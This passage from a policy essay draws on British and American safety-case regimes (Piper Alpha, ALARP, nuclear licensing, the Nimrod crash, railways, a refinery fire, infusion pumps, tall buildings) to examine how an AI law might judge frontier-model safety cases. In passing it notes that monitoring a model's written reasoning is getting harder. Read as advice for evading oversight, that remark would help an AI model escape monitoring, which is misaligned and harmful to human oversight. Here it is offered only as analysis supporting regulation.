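The proposal also depends on safety practice becoming at least partly settled. More than two years later, developers still have no agreed set of tests. If a regulator had required developers in 2024 to monitor a model's written reasoning, it would already have to reconsider that rule, because such monitoring is getting harder. Rules based on best practice would need expiry dates, much as safety cases do.

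A regulator could write some rules fairly soon. After rejecting several cases like Case B, it might require developers to test every model with tools and repeated attempts, which would settle the matter. A rule on whether safeguards are good enough for a model stronger than any before it would take much longer, because the question comes up again, with new evidence, for each generation of models. On that question, the proposal mostly postpones the problem and leaves it to the regulator in the meantime.

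Postponing it gives regulators time to learn from the cases they judge, and if they publish their reasons, developers and other regulators can learn too. A legislature that wrote its list today would have none of that experience. But a regulator tired of arguing might turn an immature practice into a rule. Under European Union law, a company that follows an official technical code is presumed to have complied with the law behind it. If the code for AI testing consisted of the industry's twelve usual tests, Case B would benefit from that presumption.

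Regulation can also move from rules towards principles, as Schuett and colleagues point out happened with nuclear power in the US. American nuclear regulation began with specific requirements meant to keep the risk of a meltdown acceptably low. These did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and critics also thought them too burdensome, so the regulator moved towards broader principles from the 1990s. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because the US military had developed nuclear technology and the first regulators knew more about it than the companies did.

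## Offshore oil and nuclear power: laws that rely on a standing expert regulator

In offshore oil and nuclear power, British law leaves the decision about a safety case to a permanent regulator with its own specialists. The offshore law followed explosions on 6 July 1988 that destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 people, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. According to a speech in Hansard (1990), the record of parliamentary debates, Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, thought that gas leaked out when night staff tried to restart a pump without knowing that someone had removed a safety valve. A rule that pumps must have safety valves would have done little to prevent this, because the staff did not know the valve was missing.

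Cullen's report came out in November 1990 with 106 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them at once (Barrell, 1992). The report called for a single offshore safety regulator with specialist inspectors. The Department of Energy had inspected the platforms until then, and Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that Cullen sharply criticised its inspectorate and wanted HSE to take over. Regulations requiring safety cases took effect in May 1993, and operators finished implementing them in November 1995, according to *U.K. offshore safety regime raises new challenges*. The change took five years from Cullen's report, even though HSE already regulated large industrial plants on land.

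### The words of the offshore test

The rules are now in *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. Under the version that took effect in July 2015, nobody may operate a production platform until the operator has submitted a safety case, normally six months ahead, and "the competent authority has accepted the safety case". The competent authority is HSE acting jointly with a government minister.

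Those words specify who judges the safety case, but not how to judge it. A separate regulation requires the operator to demonstrate that it has identified all hazards that could cause a major accident, assessed the risks, and chosen "suitable measures" to control them. The case must include "sufficient particulars" to demonstrate this, and the company's management system must be "adequate". The terms "suitable", "sufficient" and "adequate" don't define how much is required.

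The 2015 regulations are much more precise about when the regulator gets involved and what it can do. An operator must submit the design of a new platform early enough for the regulator's comments to change it, which partly avoids the problem of safety cases arriving after the main engineering choices have been made. The operator must also have an independent verifier examine the equipment that prevents major accidents, and must record any reservations the verifier has about how the checks are set up.

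The regulator stays involved after it accepts a safety case. The operator must thoroughly review the case at least every five years, or sooner if the regulator orders it. A material change to the case has no effect until the regulator accepts it. The regulator can also demand revisions, but it must explain why each one is necessary and allow at least 28 days. If it does not accept the result, it can suspend the safety case, and the platform must then stop operating. It can also stop a platform by notifying the operator that, in its opinion, the proposed precautions against a major accident do not meet the law. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Commerce Secretary would first have to find an imminent catastrophic risk.

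The operator must follow the procedures in the safety case that the regulator has accepted, and can be prosecuted for departing from them. But it has a defence if following them would not have been in the best interests of people's safety and there was no time to revise the case. People on the platform therefore sometimes have to use their own judgement instead of following the accepted case.

Much of the testing of a safety case happens during inspections. In *Explaining “Safety Case”*, Hopkins (2012) says that inspectors under such a law should check whether each control listed in a company's safety case works as intended. If a company promised in its safety case that every shift would read a log of removed valves before starting a pump, an inspector would find out whether the night shift did. Hopkins, an Australian professor who has written a book about the 2010 blowout in the Gulf of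 Mexico, thinks that without these checks a safety case may sit unused.

Leaving so much to inspectors can lead to inconsistent judgements. The Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation* says that different inspectors who assess the same installation at different times reach different conclusions, and that operators who ask for clarity are sometimes told that only a court can settle the point. It doesn't say how often this happens, but the claim is believable, since the two reviewers in the 2006 study of fallacies mostly marked different flaws. Offshore safety cases are also now 400 to 800 pages long, and very few of the workers they are meant to protect will read one.

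### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law also gives companies a general duty to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually say "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, and HSE treats the two phrases as interchangeable. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes the standard explanation, from the 1949 Court of Appeal judgment *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The owner of a mine or factory may leave out a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it requires is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. This test deliberately favours safety, so a precaution is still compulsory when its burden slightly outweighs its benefit.

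The FRONTIER Act's test compares a model's anticipated benefits with its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could justify a large risk. ALARP instead compares the cost of one more precaution with the risk that the precaution would remove, so even a very useful machine needs every worthwhile precaution.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through an example with prices from 2003. A chemical plant will run for 25 years, and each year it has a one-in-100,000 chance of exploding. An explosion would harm 360 people.

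| Harm | People | Value of preventing each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £26,736,000 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £8,288,000 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £2,050,000 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £60,000 |
| All | 360 | | £37,134,000 |

Over 25 years the chance of an explosion is about one in 4,000, so removing the danger completely is worth about £9,283:

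£37,134,000 × 1/100,000 × 25 ≈ £9,283

The company then multiplies this by a "disproportion factor", which is larger for worse accidents but unlikely to exceed 10. It might therefore have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk.

Suppose the only available fix costs £150,000, which is 16 times the benefit. The company seems free to refuse. But if the true chance of an explosion is three times the estimate, the benefit is about £27,850, the ceiling rises to about £279,000, and the company has to pay for the fix. HSE warns that inputs can easily be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and that a company that clears the threshold by less than that factor has no compelling case unless it used the extreme value. The uncertainty is much greater for frontier AI. If one expert puts the yearly chance of a disaster at one in 100,000 and another puts it at one in 1,000, the same calculation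 gives ceilings of £93,000 and £9.3 million.

HSE does not let a company use such a calculation to justify an intolerable risk or evidently poor engineering, or to avoid established good practice unless its alternative is at least as effective. Decisions about what is adequate therefore depend mostly on good practice, which took decades to build up. Hopkins explains that courts deciding whether a precaution was reasonably practicable often look at what the industry normally does. A company that falls short of this will struggle to defend itself. Meeting it is usually a sufficient defence, though a 1982 judgment shows that a court can still find that a better method was practicable.

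Official guidance clarified the meaning further. In 1987, an inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE then published a framework with two limits on risk, like those Buhl and colleagues describe, and called anything below the lower limit "broadly acceptable". In 2001 HSE extended the framework to every industry and proposed one in a million per year as a broadly acceptable risk of death for a member of the public. HSE guidance also covers narrower questions. For example, if a precaution moves some of the risk onto other people, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* tells inspectors to subtract the added risk from the benefit.

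Lawyers still disagree about the phrase "gross disproportion". Lord Mance, a Supreme Court judge, called it an "unjustified gloss" on the statute, and some people think his comment is binding while others do not (Fingleton, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, 2025). In March 2026, 77 years after *Edwards*, the government promised to define the phrase in legislation (UK Government, *Building our nuclear nation*, 2026).

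Hopkins and Fingleton also disagree about how to decide what ALARP requires. The offshore regulator favoured cost-benefit analysis when safety cases began but later moved towards good practice, a change Hopkins supports. Some estimates value a life at $9.7 million in Japan and under $1 million in Taiwan. Hopkins finds it indefensible that a company could use such figures to justify spending far less on gas pipeline safety in a poorer country. Fingleton, an economist, wants more cost-benefit analysis, because good practice tends to get stricter whenever a company does more than it has to.

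Each objection seems fair, and the British system can at least use one method to check the other. A regulator of frontier AI would have trouble with both methods. Doing the calculation requires a probability that nobody can estimate well, and relying on good practice requires an industry that has done the same thing long enough to learn what works. An AI law could easily copy the words "as low as reasonably practicable", but the case law and guidance that interpret them concern mines, factories and reactors.

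### "Adequate" in a nuclear licence

British nuclear regulation already depends on the word "adequate". Fingleton explains that the conditions in a nuclear site licence mainly require the operator to "make and implement adequate arrangements" for safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), an independent statutory body, decides whether the arrangements are good enough. A company with a new reactor can also ask ONR for a voluntary general assessment of the design, which has three increasingly detailed steps.

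ONR's inspectors judge safety cases using its Safety Assessment Principles. These contain nine numerical targets, most of which are not legally binding. Each target has an upper and a lower level. ONR expects any new plant to be at or below the upper level. Once a plant is down to the lower level, inspectors stop asking for more, because further checking would be a poor use of their time. The operator still has to go further if that is reasonably practicable.

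The lower level for people living near a plant shows how a vague legal duty can become a number. Radiation experts assume that each sievert of radiation adds 5 percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer, and that small doses add proportionately small risks. Dividing the broadly acceptable risk by this figure gives a dose:

0.000001 per year ÷ 0.05 per sievert = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts, per year

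| Source or limit | Millisieverts |
| --- | --- |
| ONR's lower level for the public, per year | 0.02 |
| One transatlantic flight | about 0.08 |
| International recommendation for the most a single source should add, per year | 0.3 |
| British legal limit for the public, per year | 1 |
| Average dose in Britain from all sources, per year | 2.7 |

The formula gives inspectors something they can measure or calculate, though some critics think very small doses do less harm than it assumes, or none. Nobody has a similar formula for turning an AI model's test scores into a yearly chance of catastrophe, so an AI regulator that adopted the one-in-a-million figure would not know what to look for.

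ONR can also change its targets without a new statute. It lowered some of them in 2006 because doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the danger from radiation had barely changed. It is now revising the principles again. It asked for public comments in July 2026 and expected to publish the final version in December, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

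### What too much caution costs

In 2025 the government asked a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by Fingleton, how to build nuclear projects faster without making them less safe. In its final report in November, the taskforce praised the industry's safety record and the regulators' expertise, but called for a "radical reset". Britain had become the most expensive country in the world for nuclear projects, and the taskforce blamed much of this on regulation. It thought ALARP had become a ratchet. An unusually cautious plant becomes an example of good practice, inspectors expect the next plant to match it, and companies pay for the extra precautions because arguing against them seems harder.

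The taskforce's examples show that false refusal can happen without a formal refusal. Hitachi-GE submitted a reactor design with the spent fuel pool high in the building, as in other reactors of its type. Some ONR inspectors objected, citing a 30 cm lift limit at Sizewell B, which has a fundamentally different design. One of the alternatives they suggested needed a 230-metre ramp. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after Hitachi-GE had spent a lot of extra time and money.

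The same reactor also acquired expensive air filters that cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that means the public limit, the filters spared a person at most 0.0001 millisieverts a year, which on the standard assumption is a one-in-200-million chance of a fatal cancer. HSE values preventing a cancer death at twice the usual figure for a death, or about £2.7 million in 2003 prices. The benefit is then worth about 1.3 pence per exposed person per year, or 13 pence with a disproportion factor of 10. The filters would probably have failed a proper ALARP calculation.

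In another case, a company decided not to build parts of its plant as factory-made modules, which could have saved substantial time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would disapprove. The regulator told the taskforce that nobody had asked, so a record of refusals would not include this case. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, however, successfully argued for less demanding earthquake protection on a new facility and saved about £94 million and nine months.

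These examples are good evidence that the system sometimes demands too much, but they don't show how often. The taskforce picked them, and it kept its supporting evidence confidential so that people would speak freely. It also took the government's commitment to more nuclear power as given. Some of the largest costs it describes have nothing to do with safety cases, such as £700 million for measures to protect fish at the Hinkley Point C power station. The taskforce also blames the industry, because near-monopolies have little reason to resist an expensive demand when customers or taxpayers will cover it. AI developers compete fiercely, so they would probably complain much sooner.

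Stop Sizewell C, which campaigns against a new power station, had already rejected the criticism. Its *Evidence to Nuclear Regulatory Task Force* (2025) argued that nuclear regulation is generally proportionate, and that politicians were using inaccurate rhetoric to undermine important protections.

ONR mostly agreed with the taskforce. When the interim report appeared in August, ONR (2025) acknowledged "some regulatory challenges" but pointed out that the report praised its expertise and openness. By September 2026 it had published new guidance meant to produce clearer and more proportionate safety cases, and was adopting a more flexible way of assessing reactor designs. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) quoted its chief executive, Mike Finnerty, as saying it could do this while remaining "unwavering on safety". ONR also issued a policy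 explaining that good practice is a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe. Ministers have been slower. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported that only 10 of the 47 recommendations had made significant progress by the end of September, and that some of the promised definitions of risk were more than 90 days late.

A regulator that agrees so readily with its critics may be correcting a real mistake or giving in to political pressure, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Ministers also plan to give ONR a legal objective to further the government's goals for growth, climate and national security. This could help ONR count the benefits of clean electricity, but it gives ministers another way to press for approval.

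None of the reformers wants to replace judgement with a simple number. The taskforce considered a fixed level below which a risk would always count as ALARP, but preferred a presumption that regulators could set aside for "strong and compelling reasons". In the United States, President Trump had ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to consider fixed radiation limits and to rethink its own version of ALARP. In July 2026 the commission proposed dropping the phrase because its standards allowed too much subjectivity. But Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports that the commission rejected a "go/no-go" system based entirely on fixed limits, since the evidence did not support a dose below which radiation is definitely safe. The regulator could not find a scientific basis for a simple line between safe and unsafe doses, even though radiation is far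 better understood than frontier AI.

### Whether these laws have saved lives

Comparing offshore deaths before and after safety cases were introduced would prove little about whether they work. The comparison would probably favour safety cases because Piper Alpha killed 167 people in one night in 1988, and almost any later period looks safer than one that includes that disaster. *Offshore Safety Management Systems* similarly notes that major disasters pushed up the North Sea death figures even though safety was normally of a high standard.

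A long period without a disaster is also weak evidence that safety cases work. If disasters this large happened at random about once every 30 years, and safety cases did nothing to prevent them, there would still be about a 37% chance of going 30 years without one. That chance would fall to 5% only over about 90 years. Even then, safety cases might not be the cause, because a new regulator with specialist inspectors arrived at about the same time, along with Cullen's other recommendations.

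HSE had this problem on land, where a similar law for dangerous industrial sites took effect in 1999. Hopkins describes a 2006 study for HSE that found no direct evidence that the law was reducing the risk of major accidents. The researchers had not expected to find any, because such accidents are so rare. Habli (2020) found the same shortage of evidence about safety cases in general.

Hopkins therefore relies on expert opinion. A former British regulator reported that nearly all managers at hazardous sites, and most of the workforce, thought safety cases had been very successful. Other supporters argue that the criticisms all concern bad implementation, not the basic idea. This defence makes the idea almost impossible to refute, since anyone can blame an accident on poor implementation. It also matters little to a legislator, who has to accept whatever implementation the country gets.

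The evidence that the law changes what companies do is somewhat better. Hopkins says that rigs in British waters have stronger fire protection than those in the Gulf of Mexico, and attributes this to the general duty to reduce risk. That duty lets a regulator reject a weak standard even if no specific rule forbids it. The comparison shows that operators took more precautions, but not how many lives those precautions saved.

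### What Hopkins thinks such a law needs

Hopkins was writing for Americans. After the 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, a presidential commission recommended something like the North Sea's safety cases, and Hopkins thought that people in the US misunderstood what this involved. Drawing mainly on British and Australian experience offshore, Hopkins argues that a working system needs all of the following:

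- a framework in which companies identify their major hazards and plan how to control them;
- a requirement to argue the case to a regulator, who accepts or rejects it;
- a competent, independent and well-funded regulator;
- the involvement of the workforce;
- a general legal duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

According to Hopkins in 2012, the US already required offshore companies to analyse their hazards and consult employees about the analysis, but no regulator judged the analysis before work could start. The head of the American offshore regulator said the agency would do "very few audits" itself, because companies should learn to manage themselves.

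A dispute over BP's oil refinery in Texas City shows why Hopkins wants the general duty. In 2009 the American workplace safety agency proposed fining BP $87 million, partly because some of its existing pressure-relief valves did not meet an industry standard. BP answered that the standard was only a recommended practice, and that most American refineries did not meet it either. Under a general duty, a court would have asked whether BP had done everything reasonably practicable to reduce the risk, and the standard's legal status would have mattered much less. An AI developer could make BP's argument about almost any test or safeguard today.

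Hopkins's list is an experienced observer's judgement, which he did not test by comparing countries that have all five elements with countries that have three or four. The taskforce's evidence does support the third element. It found that a shortage of experienced people, at both regulators and companies, leads to overly cautious decisions. Someone who does not understand a design well enough to defend it will ask for another filter. A weak regulator may therefore reject adequate safety cases as well as accept inadequate ones.

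Expert regulators are expensive to employ. Hopkins says that inspectors must be able to talk to company risk managers as equals, which means paying them far more than regulators usually earn. Britain has regulated nuclear safety for decades and still has not solved this problem. In March 2026 the UK Government admitted that pay for specialised regulators had not kept pace with the skill their jobs require, and that the regulators had lost expertise because of the long gap between Sizewell B and the next power station.

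According to Hopkins, many countries have made the "serious error" of thinking that passing the law was enough. Accepting or rejecting a safety case takes a lot of skill, and without it the decision becomes a rubber stamp. Hopkins gives the example of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006 and whose safety case no outside regulator ever examined.

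## Where safety cases failed or were given up: military aircraft, railways, refineries and tall buildings

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance plane with an 18-month-old safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. The crew could not reach the part of the fuselage that was on fire, and it had no automatic extinguisher. Six minutes after the first fire warning, the pilot of another plane saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet (Haddon-Cave, 2013, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*). All 14 people on board died.

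Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, and the government published his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), three years after the crash. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints its summary. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a hot-air duct. Engineers had created this danger in three steps, by fitting the duct in about 1969, adding a branch for a cooling system in about 1979, and installing permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

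### Who wrote the Nimrod's safety case and who checked it

Three organisations worked on the Nimrod safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence team that looked after the fleet managed the work and did the third phase. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The project took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

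BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire caused by the hot duct, had both labels. The danger that probably killed the crew had therefore been recorded but not properly assessed.

The three organisations let this pass for different reasons. BAE Systems planned the work badly and rushed it. Haddon-Cave found that at the handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression it had finished, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. The 2006 list of fallacies in safety arguments was based on the assumption that engineers do not deceive on purpose, which seems too generous here. The ministry's team gave the project to a relatively junior person with little supervision, and did not read the company's reports carefully. QinetiQ never clarified its role, sent someone poorly briefed to the most important meeting, and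 signed off the work without having read any of the reports. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, says that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session.

The ministry's team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classified H73 as "Tolerable".

Many of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. That record was some evidence of safety, but the RAF had started using the planes much more heavily in the late 1990s, and they had carried permanent refuelling equipment for only about half of the 30 years. In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, nobody considered what this warning meant for the safety case.

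The ministry was also short of money and attention. Its logistics organisation had to cut costs by 20% in five years and had started more than 900 cost-saving initiatives. A former senior RAF officer told the inquiry that ambitious people had once needed to manage airworthiness well, but that by 2004 their careers depended on controlling their budgets.

### Whether a better-worded law would have caught it

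The safety case failed on most of the questions that decide whether a case is adequate.

| Part of adequacy | What happened with the Nimrod | What a written rule could have done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk limit | The ministry's team rated a catastrophic fire risk "Tolerable" | Defined "tolerable", though the team would still have estimated the risk |
| Hazards | The duct fire was on the list, but nobody assessed it properly; the case did not deal with the missing extinguisher | Banned flying with open hazards, or banned fuel near hot pipes |
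| Reasoning | People inferred from 30 years of flying that the plane was safe | Very little |
| Evidence | The work contained errors of fact and of risk rating | Demanded evidence for each rating, but not good evidence |
| Confidence | The independent adviser signed without reading | Banned this, as existing rules already did |
| Scope | Nobody reconsidered the case after a duct burst on another Nimrod | Required a review after every serious incident |

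The most obvious rule, that no aircraft may fly while any hazard in its safety case is still open, would not have been enough. A clerk could enforce it by counting open hazards, and it would have exposed the unfinished work in 2004. But the ministry's team could have satisfied it by writing "Tolerable" next to H73, as it actually did, and it would have taken someone who knew about fuel and hot ducts to object.

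It would have been better to have a plain engineering rule that fuel must not be able to reach a 400-degree pipe, or that any compartment containing both must have an extinguisher. An inspector could have checked the plane against such a rule without judging anybody's argument. Safety-case enthusiasts tend to overlook this advantage of rules. However, writing the rule requires knowing how the accident would happen. People have long known that fuel catches fire on hot metal, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how a frontier AI model might cause a catastrophe.

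A stricter definition of a safety case would have made little difference to the Nimrod. Britain's defence standard, as quoted by Haddon-Cave, already requires a "compelling, comprehensive and valid case" that a system is safe in a given environment. The Nimrod's safety case fell far short of that. Anyone who read it carefully could have seen this, but QinetiQ didn't read the reports and the ministry read them badly. QinetiQ also broke existing regulations and standards by signing, so another rule against signing unread documents would have added nothing.

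Most of the blame therefore falls on the writers and reviewers. Lack of staff and money explains part of their behaviour, since an overworked team is more likely to trust the manufacturer, but it doesn't explain why BAE Systems concealed the open hazards. A regulator might have found those hazards, but nobody outside the ministry had the job of accepting or rejecting the case.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the crash. This is more believable than the similar conclusions that inquiries often reach in hindsight, because H73 was already on the list of hazards and a reviewer only had to ask why it was still open.

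### What changed after the Nimrod

Haddon-Cave thought the problem went well beyond one aircraft. Consultants were writing long safety cases for types of plane they had sometimes never seen, partly to justify their invoices. Some firms had secretaries prepare these documents. The cases gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and described old aircraft as they were designed, without considering their age. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process and seldom asked whether the argument was any good.

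He also warned about argument diagrams, which show claims and evidence as linked boxes and, in some cases he had seen, were yards long. A reader can easily mistake the size of a diagram for the strength of the argument, so a law that required developers to submit one might make weak cases look better.

None of the RAF's people at Kinloss, where the Nimrod was based, had helped write the aircraft's safety case, and very few knew it existed. Haddon-Cave wanted the people who fly and maintain a plane to have a major role in writing its safety case. He also wanted the ministry to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", for much the same reason that Leveson worries about confirmation bias and Greenblatt prefers risk reports.

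The government accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations and created a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, in April 2010. The government rejected the proposal to rename safety cases, according to the Authority's *5 Years On from Haddon-Cave* (2014).

The new regulator and its rulebook did not quickly fix the safety cases. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* says that "all too often" a case was still a store of evidence with no coherent argument connecting it to the claim. The authority's audits found that people in military aviation did not properly understand how to develop a good case. It commissioned research into the problem, which reported in October 2016, ten years after the crash. The authority did at least find the fault on its own, which nobody had been in a position to do before 2010.

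The manual also explains that in civil aviation the manufacturer, the maintenance company and the airline can each make a separate safety argument about their own part, because airliners fly in stable, well-understood conditions. Military aircraft do much more varied and dangerous work, so somebody has to make one argument that covers all the parts. Frontier AI seems closer to the military case, since customers use the same model in many different settings.

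### Why Britain's railways gave up safety cases

British railways started using safety cases in 1994, when the government was privatising them. Under the first regulations, HSE judged the safety case of Railtrack, the company that owned the track, and Railtrack judged the cases of the companies that ran trains on it. Those companies were Railtrack's paying customers, so the regulations themselves created a conflict of interest.

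In October 1999 two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in west London, killing 31 people. One driver had passed a red signal that other drivers had passed at red eight times in the previous six years. As with H73, people had long known about the danger. The UK government's *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 2000* (2000) came into force at the end of that year and made HSE responsible for accepting the train companies' safety cases too.

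Lord Cullen, who had recommended safety cases for oil platforms after Piper Alpha, led the Ladbroke Grove inquiry. Haddon-Cave's account of the evidence suggests that the railways needed more than a better choice of who judged safety cases. Cullen saw a tendency for safety cases to become bureaucratic. Companies wrote them mainly to comply with the regulations, and often hired consultants to write them. A senior railway inspector called this use of consultants "completely ineffective". Other witnesses had been surprised by how useful their employees' contributions were.

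The most telling evidence came from Major Holden, a former railway inspector, who complained that auditors followed paper trails and did not check what was happening on the ground. They compared a company's behaviour with its accepted safety case, but seldom asked "whether or not the safety case itself is adequate". A company could therefore pass every audit by following an inadequate safety case. Holden suspected that some auditors lacked the skill to judge adequacy and that others thought they only had to check compliance.

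Cullen's findings began to appear in 2001, the year work started on the Nimrod's safety case. The ministry then made nearly all the same mistakes, so publishing the lessons from one industry did little to protect another.

Britain replaced railway safety cases in April 2006, but these complaints were not the main reason. A UK government review of the new regulations gives two other reasons. A European Union directive required railways to have a safety management system, meaning a company's arrangements for finding and controlling risks, and the government took the opportunity to deregulate. The government described the safety case regime as detailed and the new requirement as similar. An Office of Rail Regulation memorandum explains that responsibility for rail safety moved from HSE to the railway regulator in the same month.

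Railways still rely on expert judgement after giving up safety cases. Infrasite's *New safety regulations for railways* describes a certification process in which a mainline company must get the safety authority to accept its safety management system. The authority now judges how the company handles risk in general, which is much like what an AI developer's safety framework describes. The safety management system doesn't have to include an argument that a particular system is safe enough.

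The Department for Transport's *Second Post Implementation Review of the ROGS* recommended keeping the 2006 railway safety regulations (ROGS). This is modest evidence that a mature industry can manage without formal safety cases. Railways have had nearly two centuries to learn how trains crash, and have detailed technical standards for signals, brakes and track. A general account of how a company manages risk is more reassuring when much of the engineering is already settled.

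### The refinery fire at Richmond, California

American officials considered safety cases for oil refineries and decided against them. On 6 August 2012 a pipe broke at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. The fire endangered 19 workers, and more than 15,000 residents went to hospital, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Board Approves Chevron Refinery Final Report with a Unanimous Vote* (2015). The board is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents and can recommend new rules but not make them.

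California already required refineries to study their hazards and follow safety procedures. The board's chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, complained that companies nevertheless had "a default right to operate", and that regulators mostly reacted after an accident or some other bad publicity (quoted in EHS Today, *CSB Proposes Major Changes to California’s Process Safety Management Regulations*). Under a safety-case regime, a refinery would instead have had to argue that it was safe before it could operate.

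In December 2013 the board's staff published a draft report urging California to adopt such a regime. The staff said it had succeeded in Britain, Norway and Australia, according to ISHN's *CSB wants big changes in California’s refinery industry regulations* (2013). At a meeting in Richmond the next month, the three board members voted 2–1 to postpone the decision.

People at the meeting disagreed about the remedy, but nobody disputed that the existing rules had failed, according to East Bay Express' *Feds Delay Safety Overhaul for Oil Refineries, Including Chevron’s Richmond Facility*. Mark Griffon, who proposed the delay, gave the staff 120 days to answer questions about whether safety cases work (Richmond Confidential's *Chemical Safety Board moves to postpone vote on refinery recommendations*). Beth Rosenberg, the other member who voted for the delay, said the goal was to make the report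 stronger. Some newspapers prematurely reported the vote as a rejection, though that turned out to be roughly right.

The oil industry also wanted caution. KQED's *US Chemical Safety Board Delays Decision on Safety Regulations* (2014) reported a warning from the president of the Western States Petroleum Association that the proposals could add complexity and confusion to safety programmes with a long record of success. This argument was weak because a fire had sent thousands of people to hospital only 17 months earlier.

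Griffon's question was much better, but 120 days was too short to answer it. The 2006 study for HSE had already failed to find direct evidence that a similar law worked. Wilkinson's review of Leveson's criticisms, which the board put on its website, shows how little evidence either side had. Wilkinson objected that published North Sea data did not support one of Leveson's statements, and that Leveson's paper gave too much space to the Nimrod. The second complaint is fair. The Nimrod shows how badly a safety case can go wrong, but people study it because its safety case failed, so it can't show how often safety cases fail. Wilkinson's reply doesn't establish that safety cases prevent accidents, either.

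Staffing and enforcement were also practical obstacles. An inspector who finds that a refinery skipped a required study can cite the company for breaking a rule. Under a safety-case law, the same inspector would have to tell experienced refinery engineers that their study was poor, and the state might have to defend that opinion in court. BP's response to the Texas City fine shows how a company might resist. A state that adopted safety cases without hiring specialists or imposing a general duty to reduce risk could have ended up with longer documents and no more power to reject them.

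The members of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board settled their differences by asking for less, agreeing unanimously that California should strengthen its existing rules (*CSB Releases Board Approved Regulatory Report on Chevron Refinery Fire*, November 2014). Thompson reported in *Despite CSB Vote, Parts of ‘Safety Case’ Will be in State Refinery* that state officials had already planned to borrow parts of the safety-case approach.

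California's new refinery rules, which took effect in 2017, require companies to consider removing a hazard before adding a safeguard against it, and to study how corrosion and other damage could weaken their equipment. The second requirement addresses the cause of the Richmond accident, in which a pipe thinned by corrosion broke. But a refinery can operate without the state first accepting a safety case. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, California chose a more demanding form of management-based regulation, which its inspectors could enforce without deciding whether a refinery was safe enough.

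### A trial run with infusion pumps

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced safety cases more gradually for infusion pumps, which deliver medicines and other fluids into patients. After many reports of problems with the pumps, it issued draft guidance in April 2010 that asked manufacturers to submit an "assurance case" with each new or modified design. Four months later, an FDA official said the first ones were inadequate, according to Medtech Insight's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (2010).

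The FDA then tested the idea before finishing the guidance, as its *Safety Assurance Case* (2014) explains. In the final version, published in December 2014, the FDA asks manufacturers for the usual claim, argument and evidence, and also asks them to consider nine kinds of hazard, including software faults, electrical faults and mistakes by pump users.

The early failures are mildly encouraging because someone at the FDA noticed them. The FDA already had reviewers who examined pumps before sale, so it could ask for safety cases without first creating a regulator to review them. Even so, the FDA took more than four years to go from draft to final guidance for one type of medical device with a known purpose. Frontier AI developers would probably submit weak cases at first too, and a regulator would need to be able to send them back without treating the whole scheme as a failure.

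### Tall buildings in England

England has recently tried to build a safety-case regime almost from nothing. In 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. In response, the Building Safety Act 2022 created a Building Safety Regulator and required safety case reports for residential buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys tall. The person or company responsible for a building must show that they have assessed the risks of fire spreading and of the structure failing, and that they are taking all reasonable steps to control them. The regulator issues a building assessment certificate if it is satisfied that they are meeting their duties.

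This acceptance test depends on an open-ended word, "reasonable", and on whether the regulator is satisfied. But the law makes the reviewer's job easier by naming the dangers in advance. A reviewer of a tall building, unlike a reviewer of a frontier AI model, doesn't have to wonder whether the safety case has missed a new kind of catastrophe.

The number of buildings makes the job harder again. England has roughly 12,500 of them, and the regulator planned to assess them all in about five years. That is 2,500 reports a year, or about ten every working day. If each took four person-months, as the outside review of DeepMind's safety case did, the regulator would need more than 800 people working on nothing else:

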